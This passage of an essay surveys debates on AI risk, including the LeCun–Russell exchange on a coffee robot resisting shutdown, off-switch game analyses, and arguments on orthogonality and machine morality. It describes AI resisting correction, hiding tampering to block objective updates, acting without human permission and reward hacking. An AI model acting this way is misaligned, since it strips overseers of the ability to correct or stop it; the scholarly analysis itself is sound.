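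LeCun's third answer was that only rather incompetent people would build such a machine without a way to add new terms to its objective when it behaved badly. He compared these terms to the education and laws that shape people. The designers would deal with the locked door this way, but the robot has a reason to prevent it. If the new term would reduce its reward from 0.998 to 0.99, the robot could preserve up to 0.008 by stopping the update, perhaps by hiding what it had done to the door. LeCun pointed out that people can modify a machine's firmware directly, which they cannot do to one another. That is an advantage, provided they notice the problem and the machine cannot interfere.

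His last two answers were about what people could do if the safeguards failed. He said that physics limits the power of any machine, and that a very intelligent one would be large and need a lot of energy, so people could attack it. He added that a virus can kill you even though it is far less intelligent than you are. In an earlier comment, which appears in Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, he explained that heat limits how much computing fits in a given volume. These are good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would be all-powerful. But the virus example is less comforting than he intended, because it also implies that a machine would not have to be smarter than people to kill them.

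Finally, LeCun said that people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. He argued that, given similar computing resources, the second would win every time because "specialized machines always beat general ones". "Always" is too strong, since general language models now do many jobs that used to need specialised programs, though chess programs still beat general-purpose systems at chess. The second machine would also need a well-designed objective, so it could go wrong in the same way as the first.

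### Killing people as a plan

Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the optimal solution. If the robot is not omnipotent, he wrote, killing people is risky because they may retaliate or have built special robots to protect themselves. If it is omnipotent, it has endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. He concluded that killing all humans would almost never be the best plan.

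Zador argues, in effect, that *c* is large when the robot uses violence. If attacking a person carries a 5 per cent chance that other people destroy the robot before it delivers the coffee, attacking yields at most 0.95, and the robot does better to leave the person alone and accept 0.99. This is a good reply to what Russell told Vanity Fair, but it does not help with the off switch, because the forcefield achieves what the locked door did. Russell answered that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

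Russell also complained that Zador was changing the problem. He compared this to denying that 2+2 equals 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador replied that the better comparison was finding two numbers that add up to 4. You could choose 642 and −638, he said, but that would not be a natural choice. He thought people focused on killing because it is one of the main solutions humans resort to.

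Whether this matters depends on how a machine chooses its plans. An ideal optimiser takes the plan with the highest expected reward, however strange it is. A system trained on human examples may well choose an ordinary plan that scores slightly lower. Russell's example assumes an ideal optimiser, and neither he nor his opponent argued about which kind engineers were likely to build.

LeCun then returned to his example of orangutans. He claimed that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, since otherwise orangutans and other non-social animals would try to dominate. But orangutans live on fruit scattered through large forests, so they would gain very little from ruling other orangutans, and instrumental convergence does not predict that they would try.

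### Facebook's own objective

About halfway through the thread, Bengio summarised the disagreement. LeCun and Zador thought people would be stupid to build in an instinct for dominance or to leave out rules that protect humans. Russell thought harm could come from an objective that was only slightly wrong, because a sufficiently powerful AI could exploit the error, much as powerful companies often act legally but immorally. Bengio said the disagreement came down to "whether we can handle the value misalignment problem". He was not certain that people could, but thought it reasonable to expect that they would be able to in future.

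He also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success while Russell was not, though neither side had given that figure. People could agree on those odds and still disagree about what to do, since a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive in 2019 amounts to nearly 8 million expected deaths.

LeCun replied that people have been correcting bad values for millennia, by bringing up children and by passing laws for adults, companies and governments. He said AI needs a way to change objectives quickly when problems appear. He gave the example of his employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

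Russell said that this "makes my point for me". He argued that Facebook's platform was not super-smart but was super-powerful, because it connected with billions of people for hours every day, and that the company had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun called the episode unremarkable, because bad side effects had emerged and the company had acted to correct them.

The Facebook case counts against LeCun's claim that only stupid people would make this mistake, because capable engineers at a rich company chose an objective that they later had to replace. The software did nothing to stop them from replacing it, but a program that ranks posts can't plan for its engineers' actions or resist them. The episode is therefore poor evidence about machines that can do both.

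LeCun had also said that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with the example of climate change, which nobody designed and many people consider an existential or near-existential threat. He described fossil-fuel companies as machines for maximising profit that had foreseen global warming decades earlier and outwitted everyone else. The comparison with AI is loose, because people run those companies and could in principle decide to stop. Climate change is still a good counterexample to LeCun's statement, at least for anyone who considers it that dangerous.

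LeCun then argued that the discussion was premature because essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained each system in advance, he said, and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he said, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) opened with that line and ended with the question of how much effort to spend on a problem that was only theoretical. That was a reasonable question in 2019, before autonomous systems were on sale.

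Towards the end, LeCun listed where he thought the participants agreed and disagreed. He thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He also thought they agreed that there should be an easy way to train minor aspects of the objective through simple interaction, as people do with children. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people "(somehow)" could not modify. He did not list evolution, the article's main subject, as a point of agreement or disagreement.

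Bengio still worried that people would have less warning before they had to react. He wrote that this is because companies, governments and perhaps AI systems can exploit a flawed objective more easily, and do more damage with it, as they gain power.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell did not think designers could solve the problem by writing down the right objective in advance. He wanted them to abandon what he called the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that it takes as known. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) restates the three principles he proposed instead: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

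According to Russell's slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), a robot built this way would treat an order for coffee as evidence that the person values coffee more than the robot would otherwise have assumed. The robot does not know how much people value everything else in the house, but this hardly matters if it leaves those things unchanged. It would also treat somebody reaching for the off switch as a sign that it is about to do something the person doesn't want.

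Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse this as a game with a single decision. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0.

Act immediately: (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × −1) = 0.2

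Switch itself off: 0

Wait for an informed human to decide: (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.6

Waiting is worth 0.4 more than acting because the human stops the robot exactly when it would do harm. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone. Locking the kitchen door would lose it the same 0.4, so it has no reason to do that either, and the designers do not need a separate penalty for each way of preventing a shutdown.

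The paper gives a general formula for the robot's incentive to wait, Δ:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the value of the action to the human, π(U) is the probability that the human lets it go ahead, and E is the expected value under the robot's beliefs. If the human always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

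This result depends on several assumptions, including that the human is competent. Suppose instead that the human makes the right choice with probability *q*. Waiting is then worth *q* − 0.4, which beats acting only if *q* is above 0.6. In this example, where a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot waits only if the human is more likely to be right than the robot is. If the robot were 99 per cent sure that its action was good, the human would have to be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

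Sometimes a robot should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. The danger is a robot that is confident but wrong and treats adults much like toddlers. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to ask the human but is too inefficient to be useful.

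The robot must also lose little by asking. If waiting reduced the payoff by more than 0.4 in the example, the robot would act without permission. The model covers only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about the objective. According to the paper, if the robot could learn about human preferences in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

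Even a perfectly rational human may not be enough if the robot knows things that the human does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which Russell also co-wrote, give an example about deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The AI knows only whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and if the code runs it has these values:

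| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. So an AI that has exactly the same goals as the human will act without asking the human half the time.

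The AI does this for the human's benefit, so the example is not a disaster. But it shows that Russell's remedy cannot guarantee deference when the AI knows more than the human, which is when people would most want the guarantee. Garber and colleagues also prove that the obvious fixes, giving the human more information or the AI less, sometimes make the AI defer less often. The problem disappears if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, because the human can then safely make the decision.

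All of these results start with a robot whose objective is to satisfy human preferences. Engineers would have to build that robot first, and a flaw in how it interpreted human behaviour could do the same damage as a flaw in a fixed objective. Bengio said in the thread that he liked Russell's approach but that there was much more research to do.

### Turner's review

The AI researcher Alex Turner later reviewed the exchange and found it badly confused. In the summer of 2019 he had been trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, but his proofs were not ready when the argument began. He had spent two summers working at Russell's research centre, as he mentions in *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* (2019), so he was not a neutral judge. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but he thought everyone involved was missing the right question.

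Turner criticised the logic of the article's subheading, arguing that evolution may produce a survival instinct, but it does not follow that anything which did not evolve will lack one. He gave LeCun and Zador credit for asking why people, who choose a machine's objective, would have to choose one that rewards seeking power. He first ridiculed the remark about orangutans, then softened when a reader defended it. He conceded that orangutans suggest an agent can have some intelligence without seeking power, but said they do not establish that instrumental subgoals are weak in general.

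Turner objected that neither side was discussing probabilities. Russell had described a machine whose best policy was to disable the human, and Zador had described circumstances in which that was not the best policy, but both descriptions can be correct. Turner thought they should have asked how likely seeking power is to be the best policy, given the environment and the range of objectives a machine might have, or how likely training is to produce a machine that seeks power.

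Turner and his colleagues later published theorems on this question, and philosophers still dispute what the theorems imply. Thorstad argues that they do not establish that machines will seek power to a catastrophic degree. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he adds that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many final goals, so an agent with such goals might have good reason to accept a shutdown that prevented the catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends an important "kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence, but finds that in many situations no suitable measure of power ranks the agent's options, so the thesis does not help predict what the agent will do.

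The exchange did establish that a machine can have a reason to resist shutdown without an evolved instinct. LeCun conceded this in his first answer when he said the robot's self-preservation instinct would disappear once it delivered the coffee, which implies that it had one until then. After that, he defended the safeguards claim. Nobody in the thread had evidence about how often designers would get an objective dangerously wrong, or whether they would notice in time to correct it.

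LeCun continued to argue in 2023 and 2026 that intelligent machines need not want to dominate. Bengio became more worried, and by 2025 he was warning about machines with their own "preservation goals", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*.

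## 2021 to 2024: whether knowing more makes an agent more moral

Pinker and LeCun argued that an intelligent machine would have no wish to rule people, an argument that doesn't require the machine to be good. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, came much closer to claiming that smarter machines will be kinder. He was working on safety at OpenAI that year, and friends who feared AI kept asking why he wasn't more frightened. Part of his answer was that bullies had made his schooldays miserable, and he did not want to treat a machine as an enemy just because it was clever. He also argued that the version of the orthogonality thesis that matters in practice is false.

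Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips. He compares it to people with an IQ of 180 who have mastered philosophy and science but now care mostly about heroin. He thinks such cases are unusual, and that when intelligence and goals are this unrelated, something has normally separated them. He says he believes at most in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

### Education and moral progress

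Aaronson's main reason is that he thinks education improves people's goals as well as their skills. If learning only made people better at getting what they already want, you should hope that people who share your values learn as much as possible and that everyone else stays ignorant, which he can't accept. He admits that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's nuclear programme, had never learned how to build the bomb. On the whole, though, he credits education with widening people's sympathies and leading to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

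The orthogonality thesis is compatible with the view that education makes people more moral, because knowledge could improve people without improving every possible mind. Nearly all human beings start with some sympathy for others, and moral education depends on it. A teacher who describes life on a slave ship relies on the pupils already caring when somebody suffers. The same lesson would give a paperclip maximiser accurate information about slave ships without making it care about the people on board.

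One of Aaronson's readers commented under the post that evolution gave people their kind and competitive drives, but engineers will choose an AI's drives, so they will be at fault if it values paperclips above everything else. Aaronson called this "very well-said", although it makes a good outcome depend on the builders and not on the machine's intelligence.

It is also unclear how much education improves anyone's goals. A reader of the 2023 essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* was surprised that academics believe college makes students more ethical, and called this a hypothesis worth testing. The reader also suspected that many failures of cooperation come from stupidity and not just from evil. If so, education could make people behave better without changing what they want, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. For example, two neighbours who each want a quiet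 life may end a feud once they see how much it disrupts their lives.

The history of moral progress is better evidence for Aaronson. Over several centuries, people in many countries came to care about strangers, other races and eventually animals, which the philosopher Peter Singer called the expanding circle. Much of this happened through argument, and arguments that persuaded people might also persuade a machine. But people also grew richer over those centuries, and enslaved people and women fought for their own freedom, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from knowledge alone. Today's AI systems learn from the writing this history produced and may well absorb its conclusions, but they would be getting them from training data rather than reaching them through intelligence alone.

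### Scientists and Nazism

Aaronson also appeals to the Second World War, which he calls a "civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". He says the Nazis with doctorates were mostly mediocrities who resented first-rate colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert, and names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. In his account, the more moral side won partly because it attracted the smarter and more thoughtful people.

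The history is more mixed than Aaronson suggests. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, supported Hitler years before he took power. Many of the scientists Aaronson lists on the Allied side, such as Leo Szilard and Lise Meitner, were of Jewish descent, and the Nazis drove them out. They could not have joined the Nazi cause whatever their character, so their absence from it is little evidence of how intelligence affects morals. The winning side also included Stalin's Soviet Union.

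Even in Aaronson's version, decency came first and attracted talented people. A country that doesn't persecute scientists will have more of them, but this isn't evidence that making someone more intelligent makes them more decent.

Criminologists have more systematic evidence, which shows that people with higher IQ scores commit less violent crime on average. But that correlation comes from one species over a narrow range of ability, and clever people may be less violent only because they have better ways of getting what they want. Extending the correlation to a machine far outside that range would be reckless.

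Aaronson made a stronger point about ChatGPT, whose goal could be described as being friendly and helpful, predicting the next word accurately, both, or neither. He suggested that powerful AIs may also have partial or changeable goals instead of pursuing one thing obsessively. He said he was "just enough of a moral realist" to think that if one of those goals were to pursue and apply wisdom, it would rule out killing people for paperclips. He did not regard this as a guarantee. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent, and he wanted research to continue with extreme caution.

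### From moral truth to moral conduct

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them. *Motivational internalism* is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. Externalists hold that a person could sincerely make that judgement and have no motivation to act on it.

A philosophical argument that superintelligent machines will be good to people needs four premises:

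1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. An agent that knew them would act on them.
4. Acting on them would be good for people.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. If each premise is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a machine could recognize that an act is immoral without being motivated to avoid it. He considers a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. Somebody tells it that killing all humans would be bad. If "bad" means bad for the machine's goal, the statement is false as long as the killing doesn't lose it any games. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments",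 the statement is true and the machine can easily work that out, but it has no reason to care. Häggström imagines its reaction as "Yes, but so what". The same applies if "bad" means that the world contains more suffering and less pleasure.

Suppose moral realism is right and the Ten Commandments are the objective moral truth. Häggström agrees that this makes the machine more likely to spare people. But it still has to discover that the Commandments have this status, and the discovery has to compel it to obey them. It could know exactly what they forbid without learning that they are objectively binding, or it could learn this and still pursue its existing goal, such as playing Go. He calls the combination of conditions that would force a superintelligence to act on objective morality the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not rule it out.

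The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of metaethicists, the philosophers who study what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and only 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks moral realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the share smaller. A poll can't settle a philosophical question, but it would be unwise to let human survival depend on a combination of views that most specialists don't hold.

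### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the argument that AI poses an existential risk is invalid because its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. They accept the first premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, only if "intelligence" means general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities at a higher level. They accept the second, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, only if it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal.

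Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, starting with general intelligence. They argue that people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to think there was more to life, so an intellect far superior to a human one should be able to do the same.

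Instrumental intelligence raises a different problem. A chess program may play brilliantly, but it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as the possibility that somebody might switch it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its view as the general does would stop before considering whether winning at chess matters.

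Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In the usual story, this machine can work out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently can't conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to allow the machine the first kind of reasoning but not the second.

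Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He argues that the machine can consider every thought on the list without accepting it. An intelligent being can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and will conclude that it isn't. Likewise, a machine that judges everything by how many games of Go it wins will reject the idea that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when the choice doesn't affect that number.

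He adds that a paperclip maximiser would seldom change its goal on reflection, because it compares goals only by how many paperclips would result.

Häggström does describe an exception, in which a stronger machine whose goal is to preserve ecosystems tells the maximiser to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger machine will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximiser gives up its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

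The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never really have had the goal of maximising paperclips, so his answer is partly a matter of definition. He concedes some circularity, because he assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, an assumption that the Moral Realism Tall Order would undermine. He has shown that an ideal maximiser would usually keep its goal, but not that engineers will build ideal maximisers. The coffee-robot argument also left that question open.

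When Müller and Cannon's paper came out, they invited criticism on the forum LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. One commenter offered a counterexample, AIXI-tl, a mathematically defined superintelligence that would need far too much computing power for anyone to build. Its goal stays fixed however intelligently it acts. Müller and Cannon had already noted in the paper that systems of this kind cannot revise their goals. The example therefore shows that an agent can plan very well without reflecting on its goals, but it leaves open what such reflection would do.

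One commenter, a moral realist, saw no conflict between that view and the orthogonality thesis. The commenter granted that the machine could discover that making paperclips is wrong, but asked how the discovery would change its behaviour. Müller and Cannon replied to another reader that, on their interpretation, the thesis says an agent cannot even consider whether a world with a lot of pleasure is better than a world with a lot of pain. This misreads the thesis, which concerns what an agent wants and places no limit on what it can think about.

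Another commenter said that even if a machine would eventually give up a pointless goal after reflecting on it, it might be too busy to reflect. It could destroy all life, fill the galaxies with computers that prove theorems about Go, and realise 30 million years later that Go doesn't matter. The commenter did not expect this, but anyone who relies on a machine to reconsider its goal needs it to do so before it causes such harm.

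Müller and Cannon do not conclude that AI is safe. They say a highly capable instrumental system could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, and that they may have missed a sound version of the argument.

### Dung's replies

Dung considers whether moral ability and intelligence might depend on each other. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations have a common root, and he points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence, and a superintelligent machine would acquire moral abilities by default, though Railton allows for exceptions.

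Dung answers that moral competence is different from moral motivation, so a superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and still want only paperclips.

Dung's distinction between competence and motivation is sound, but it does not fully answer Railton. Railton writes about responsiveness to ethical considerations, and responding to someone's pain can include wanting to relieve it. If he means that competence and motivation tend to develop together in anything that learns, he is making an empirical claim. Dung can show that the two are separable in principle, but finding out how often they separate would require evidence from real systems.

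People do sometimes revise their deepest goals, and Dung offers two explanations of why a machine might not. The first is that a person's real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is unconvincing, since people also care about their religion or their country for its own sake and sometimes stop caring. The second, better explanation is that humans and AI systems are very different, so even if intelligence shapes goals in people, it might not do so in machines.

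Dung then turns to the argument from moral realism and internalism. He grants his opponents a strong form of internalism, which holds that every sincere moral judgement brings some motivation. Many internalists claim this only for people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

Even strong internalists have to accept that there can be amoralists, people who understand moral theory thoroughly, and may give excellent ethical advice, but feel no pull to follow it themselves. They say that an amoralist who calls something wrong is not making a genuine moral judgement, and may only be using the word as other people use it. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. An internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

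According to internalism, a genuine moral judgement requires the right motivation, so a machine's intelligence alone doesn't show that it makes genuine moral judgements. Even an agent with some motivation to act on its judgement may not do so. A person may sincerely believe that they ought to give more to charity, feel a real pull to do so, and still spend the money on a holiday.

Dung also gives a positive argument for orthogonality, based on reinforcement learning. In this method, engineers reward a system for certain results, and training makes it better at obtaining that reward. The engineers can choose more or less any reward. Systems trained on video games have become very good at scoring highly through pointless behaviour the designers didn't intend, such as going round in circles forever.

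Dung acknowledges that video games are narrow, and that it remains an open question whether engineers could use an arbitrary reward to train a system to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks. The argument may not cover systems trained in other ways. Dung also assumes that the reward determines the system's final goal, but it may not. Evolution favoured people who had children, yet people invented contraception. Similarly, rewards might help shape a system's preferences without leading it to pursue reward itself. This possibility weakens Dung's inference, but it gives no reason to expect the preferences to be good.

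### What a moral machine might do

People might not survive even if a machine discovers the truth about morality and acts on it. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that the right action produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If this theory is true, a perfectly moral machine should convert as much matter as it can into "hedonium", Bostrom's name for matter arranged to experience the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the machine would replace them. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost the entire accessible universe becomes hedonium but people keep a preserve, perhaps the Milky Way.

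People would fare better under a machine that followed other moral theories, but they wouldn't be guaranteed a good life. A machine that recognised only duties not to kill or deceive could leave people unharmed but poor while other machines took over the economy. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that a just society is one whose rules people would choose without knowing what position they would occupy in it. A machine that followed this theory would protect people if it counted them as members of its society. But most people who find Rawls persuasive have never applied his test to battery hens, and a superintelligence might overlook people in the same way.

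Dung says that if human extinction were the morally best outcome, people probably ought not to resist it. Müller and Cannon say that one should probably not call it a risk in that case, and they think there are some arguments that extinction would be best. This position is consistent, but it loses most of the appeal of the claim that smarter machines will be kinder, which people take to mean that they and their children will be safe.

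*Against Coercion* (2026) presents a hopeful version of the argument under the name "natural alignment", which holds that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also notes that moral laws, unlike physical laws, can be broken, and that people deserve praise and blame only because they can break them. By that reasoning, an AI that was a genuine moral agent could break them too.

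### Possible and likely

People who reject the benevolence claim can also conclude too much, by treating the orthogonality thesis as a forecast when it is only about what is possible. The name makes this mistake easier to make, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated.

One common argument holds that a superintelligence will almost certainly have a goal incompatible with human survival, because only a tiny fraction of the enormous range of possible goals are compatible with it. This would follow if machines got their goals at random. But almost all the people who build AI want to go on living, and they choose training methods and data with some idea of what will result. It is even conceivable that a machine can't learn to predict people well without acquiring some concern for them. None of this shows that a superintelligence will be safe, but it does mean that an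 argument for danger has to address how engineers build these systems and where the process may go wrong.

Häggström reports a suggestion from Armstrong that falls between the orthogonality thesis and the Moral Realism Tall Order. If a machine's final goal can change as the machine reflects on it, the orthogonality thesis implies that it could settle on almost any goal. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, it could settle only on the goal that objective morality prescribes. But there might also be a moderate number of goals on which it could settle, some good for people and others terrible. Engineers would then have to start the machine close enough to a good one.

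Uncertainty about all this lowers the risk without removing it. Let *t* be the probability that intelligence leads a machine to a morality that is good for people, and let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if it doesn't. If a machine that reached this morality would never cause a catastrophe, the overall risk is:

(1 − *t*) × *r*

With *t* at 50 per cent and *r* at 10 per cent, the risk is 5 per cent. Even a very optimistic *t* of 90 per cent leaves a risk of 1 per cent, far higher than anyone would accept from an aircraft.

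In *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, the essayist puts the chance that the thesis is true at about half, but still gives AI about an 8 per cent chance of ending humanity. The central example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man strangely indifferent to future Tuesdays. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than mild pain next Wednesday, though he knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. The essayist argues that a fully rational person would see that the day of the week doesn't matter, and that a mind vastly more intelligent than any human would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

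However, Parfit's man knows what will happen and how much it will hurt, so he has no factual mistake that better prediction and planning could correct. Most people would still call him irrational, but rationality in that sense includes more than the skills that would make a machine powerful.

The essayist also argues that a machine able to take over the world would have to understand mathematics, and that a mind that can discover abstract mathematical truths should be able to discover moral ones. But the machine would have a reason to find and correct its mathematical mistakes, because they would ruin its plans. It might not have the same reason to correct a mistake about what is worth wanting, because its plans could still succeed perfectly.

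The essay is more persuasive about thought experiments. It is easy to imagine a genius who reasons well about everything except evolution, which he rejects, but this is poor evidence that a superintelligence would probably reject evolution. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser is equally poor evidence that anyone's training methods would produce one.

### Selection pressure

Some recent critics think evolution explains why intelligence and values go together. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This argument works best for evolved minds, whereas Pinker was reassured by the fact that machines did not evolve. Even in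 evolved minds, the built-in values chiefly serve the organism's own needs, and a machine with such values could be a dangerous rival.

The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* draws partly on the philosopher Nick Land. The essayist accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but questions whether such a machine would keep its original goal through realistic training, competition and self-modification.

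The essayist thinks that a trivial goal would become a burden. As the machine learned more physics, its understanding of the world would change radically, and it would have to keep translating "paperclip" into its new concepts. It would also have to resist changes to itself that made it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. Rivals that valued intelligence and power for their own sake would not have these burdens, so over time they would tend to win. The surviving goal would be intelligence itself, pursued without limit.

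The essayist finds weak support for this in human history. Evolution gave people simple drives for food, sex and status, and their intelligence developed these into pursuits such as monastic life, category theory and building the Large Hadron Collider. The essayist asks why a far greater intelligence would leave its original goal untouched when human intelligence changed its own goals so much.

But a paperclip maximiser can value intelligence as a means. It could study physics and gather computing power while it had rivals, then make its paperclips once it was safe from them. The essayist grants this, and replies that competition tests whether a goal survives repeated reflection and changes in understanding. How much this matters depends on how much effort it takes to keep the goal. The essayist gives no estimate, and adapting the goal to a new understanding might take a trivial share of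 a superintelligence's effort.

Selection also needs competitors. If one machine gained control early, it could prevent any rival from arising and keep whatever goal it had. The essayist considers this the strongest objection, and answers that a lone machine would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for new threats. Those tasks take intelligence, but the machine could do them and still want paperclips.

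Competition does not always favour the most intelligent, either. One commenter pointed out that ants have been enormously successful by adapting closely to their surroundings, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete a few very clever ones. The essayist replied that ants are not competing with people to rule the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

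According to the essay, evidence against its thesis would include AI models that keep to their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, and intelligence-seeking systems that regularly lose to systems with narrow goals in complex environments.

If the argument from selection is right, no machine will turn the universe into paperclips, but people will be no safer. A machine pursuing unlimited intelligence would need matter and energy to run more computers, so it would have the same reason as the paperclip maximiser to take them from people. When a commenter warned that a self-aware AI would value itself above humans, the essayist agreed and denied having argued that peaceful coexistence was likely.

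## 2022 to 2024: restatements by executives and public intellectuals

In July 2023, just after launching his company xAI, Elon Musk told an audience on Twitter that its purpose was to understand the universe. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, reported his theory that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truthful, because a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence. Musk said that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than people.

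He took the danger seriously. He said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but he didn't think that was realistic. He didn't want to simply program a machine to be good, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

### Musk and the fruit flies

Musk is mostly making the safeguards claim, that builders can choose a harmless goal. His argument sounds like the benevolence claim, and the headline on Shin's article presented it as a belief that a smarter AI is less likely to wipe people out. But his machine spares people because somebody has given it a goal that favours interesting things. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser could calculate that people are more complicated than moon rock, but would use that fact only if it helped to make paperclips. Musk can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis. He also predicts that the goal he proposes would lead a very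 intelligent machine to look after people.

Three days later the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He felt "deep affection" for the plan and shared Musk's unease about programming one culture's morality into a machine. But he thought the plan would not work, and would be bad if it did.

He argued that being curious about something does not lead one to protect it, since biologists find fruit flies fascinating and the flies seldom benefit. A curious machine might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. Even if it started by studying happy people, it would eventually learn all it could from them and move on. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, but they then returned to experiments that time how long rats struggle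 before drowning.

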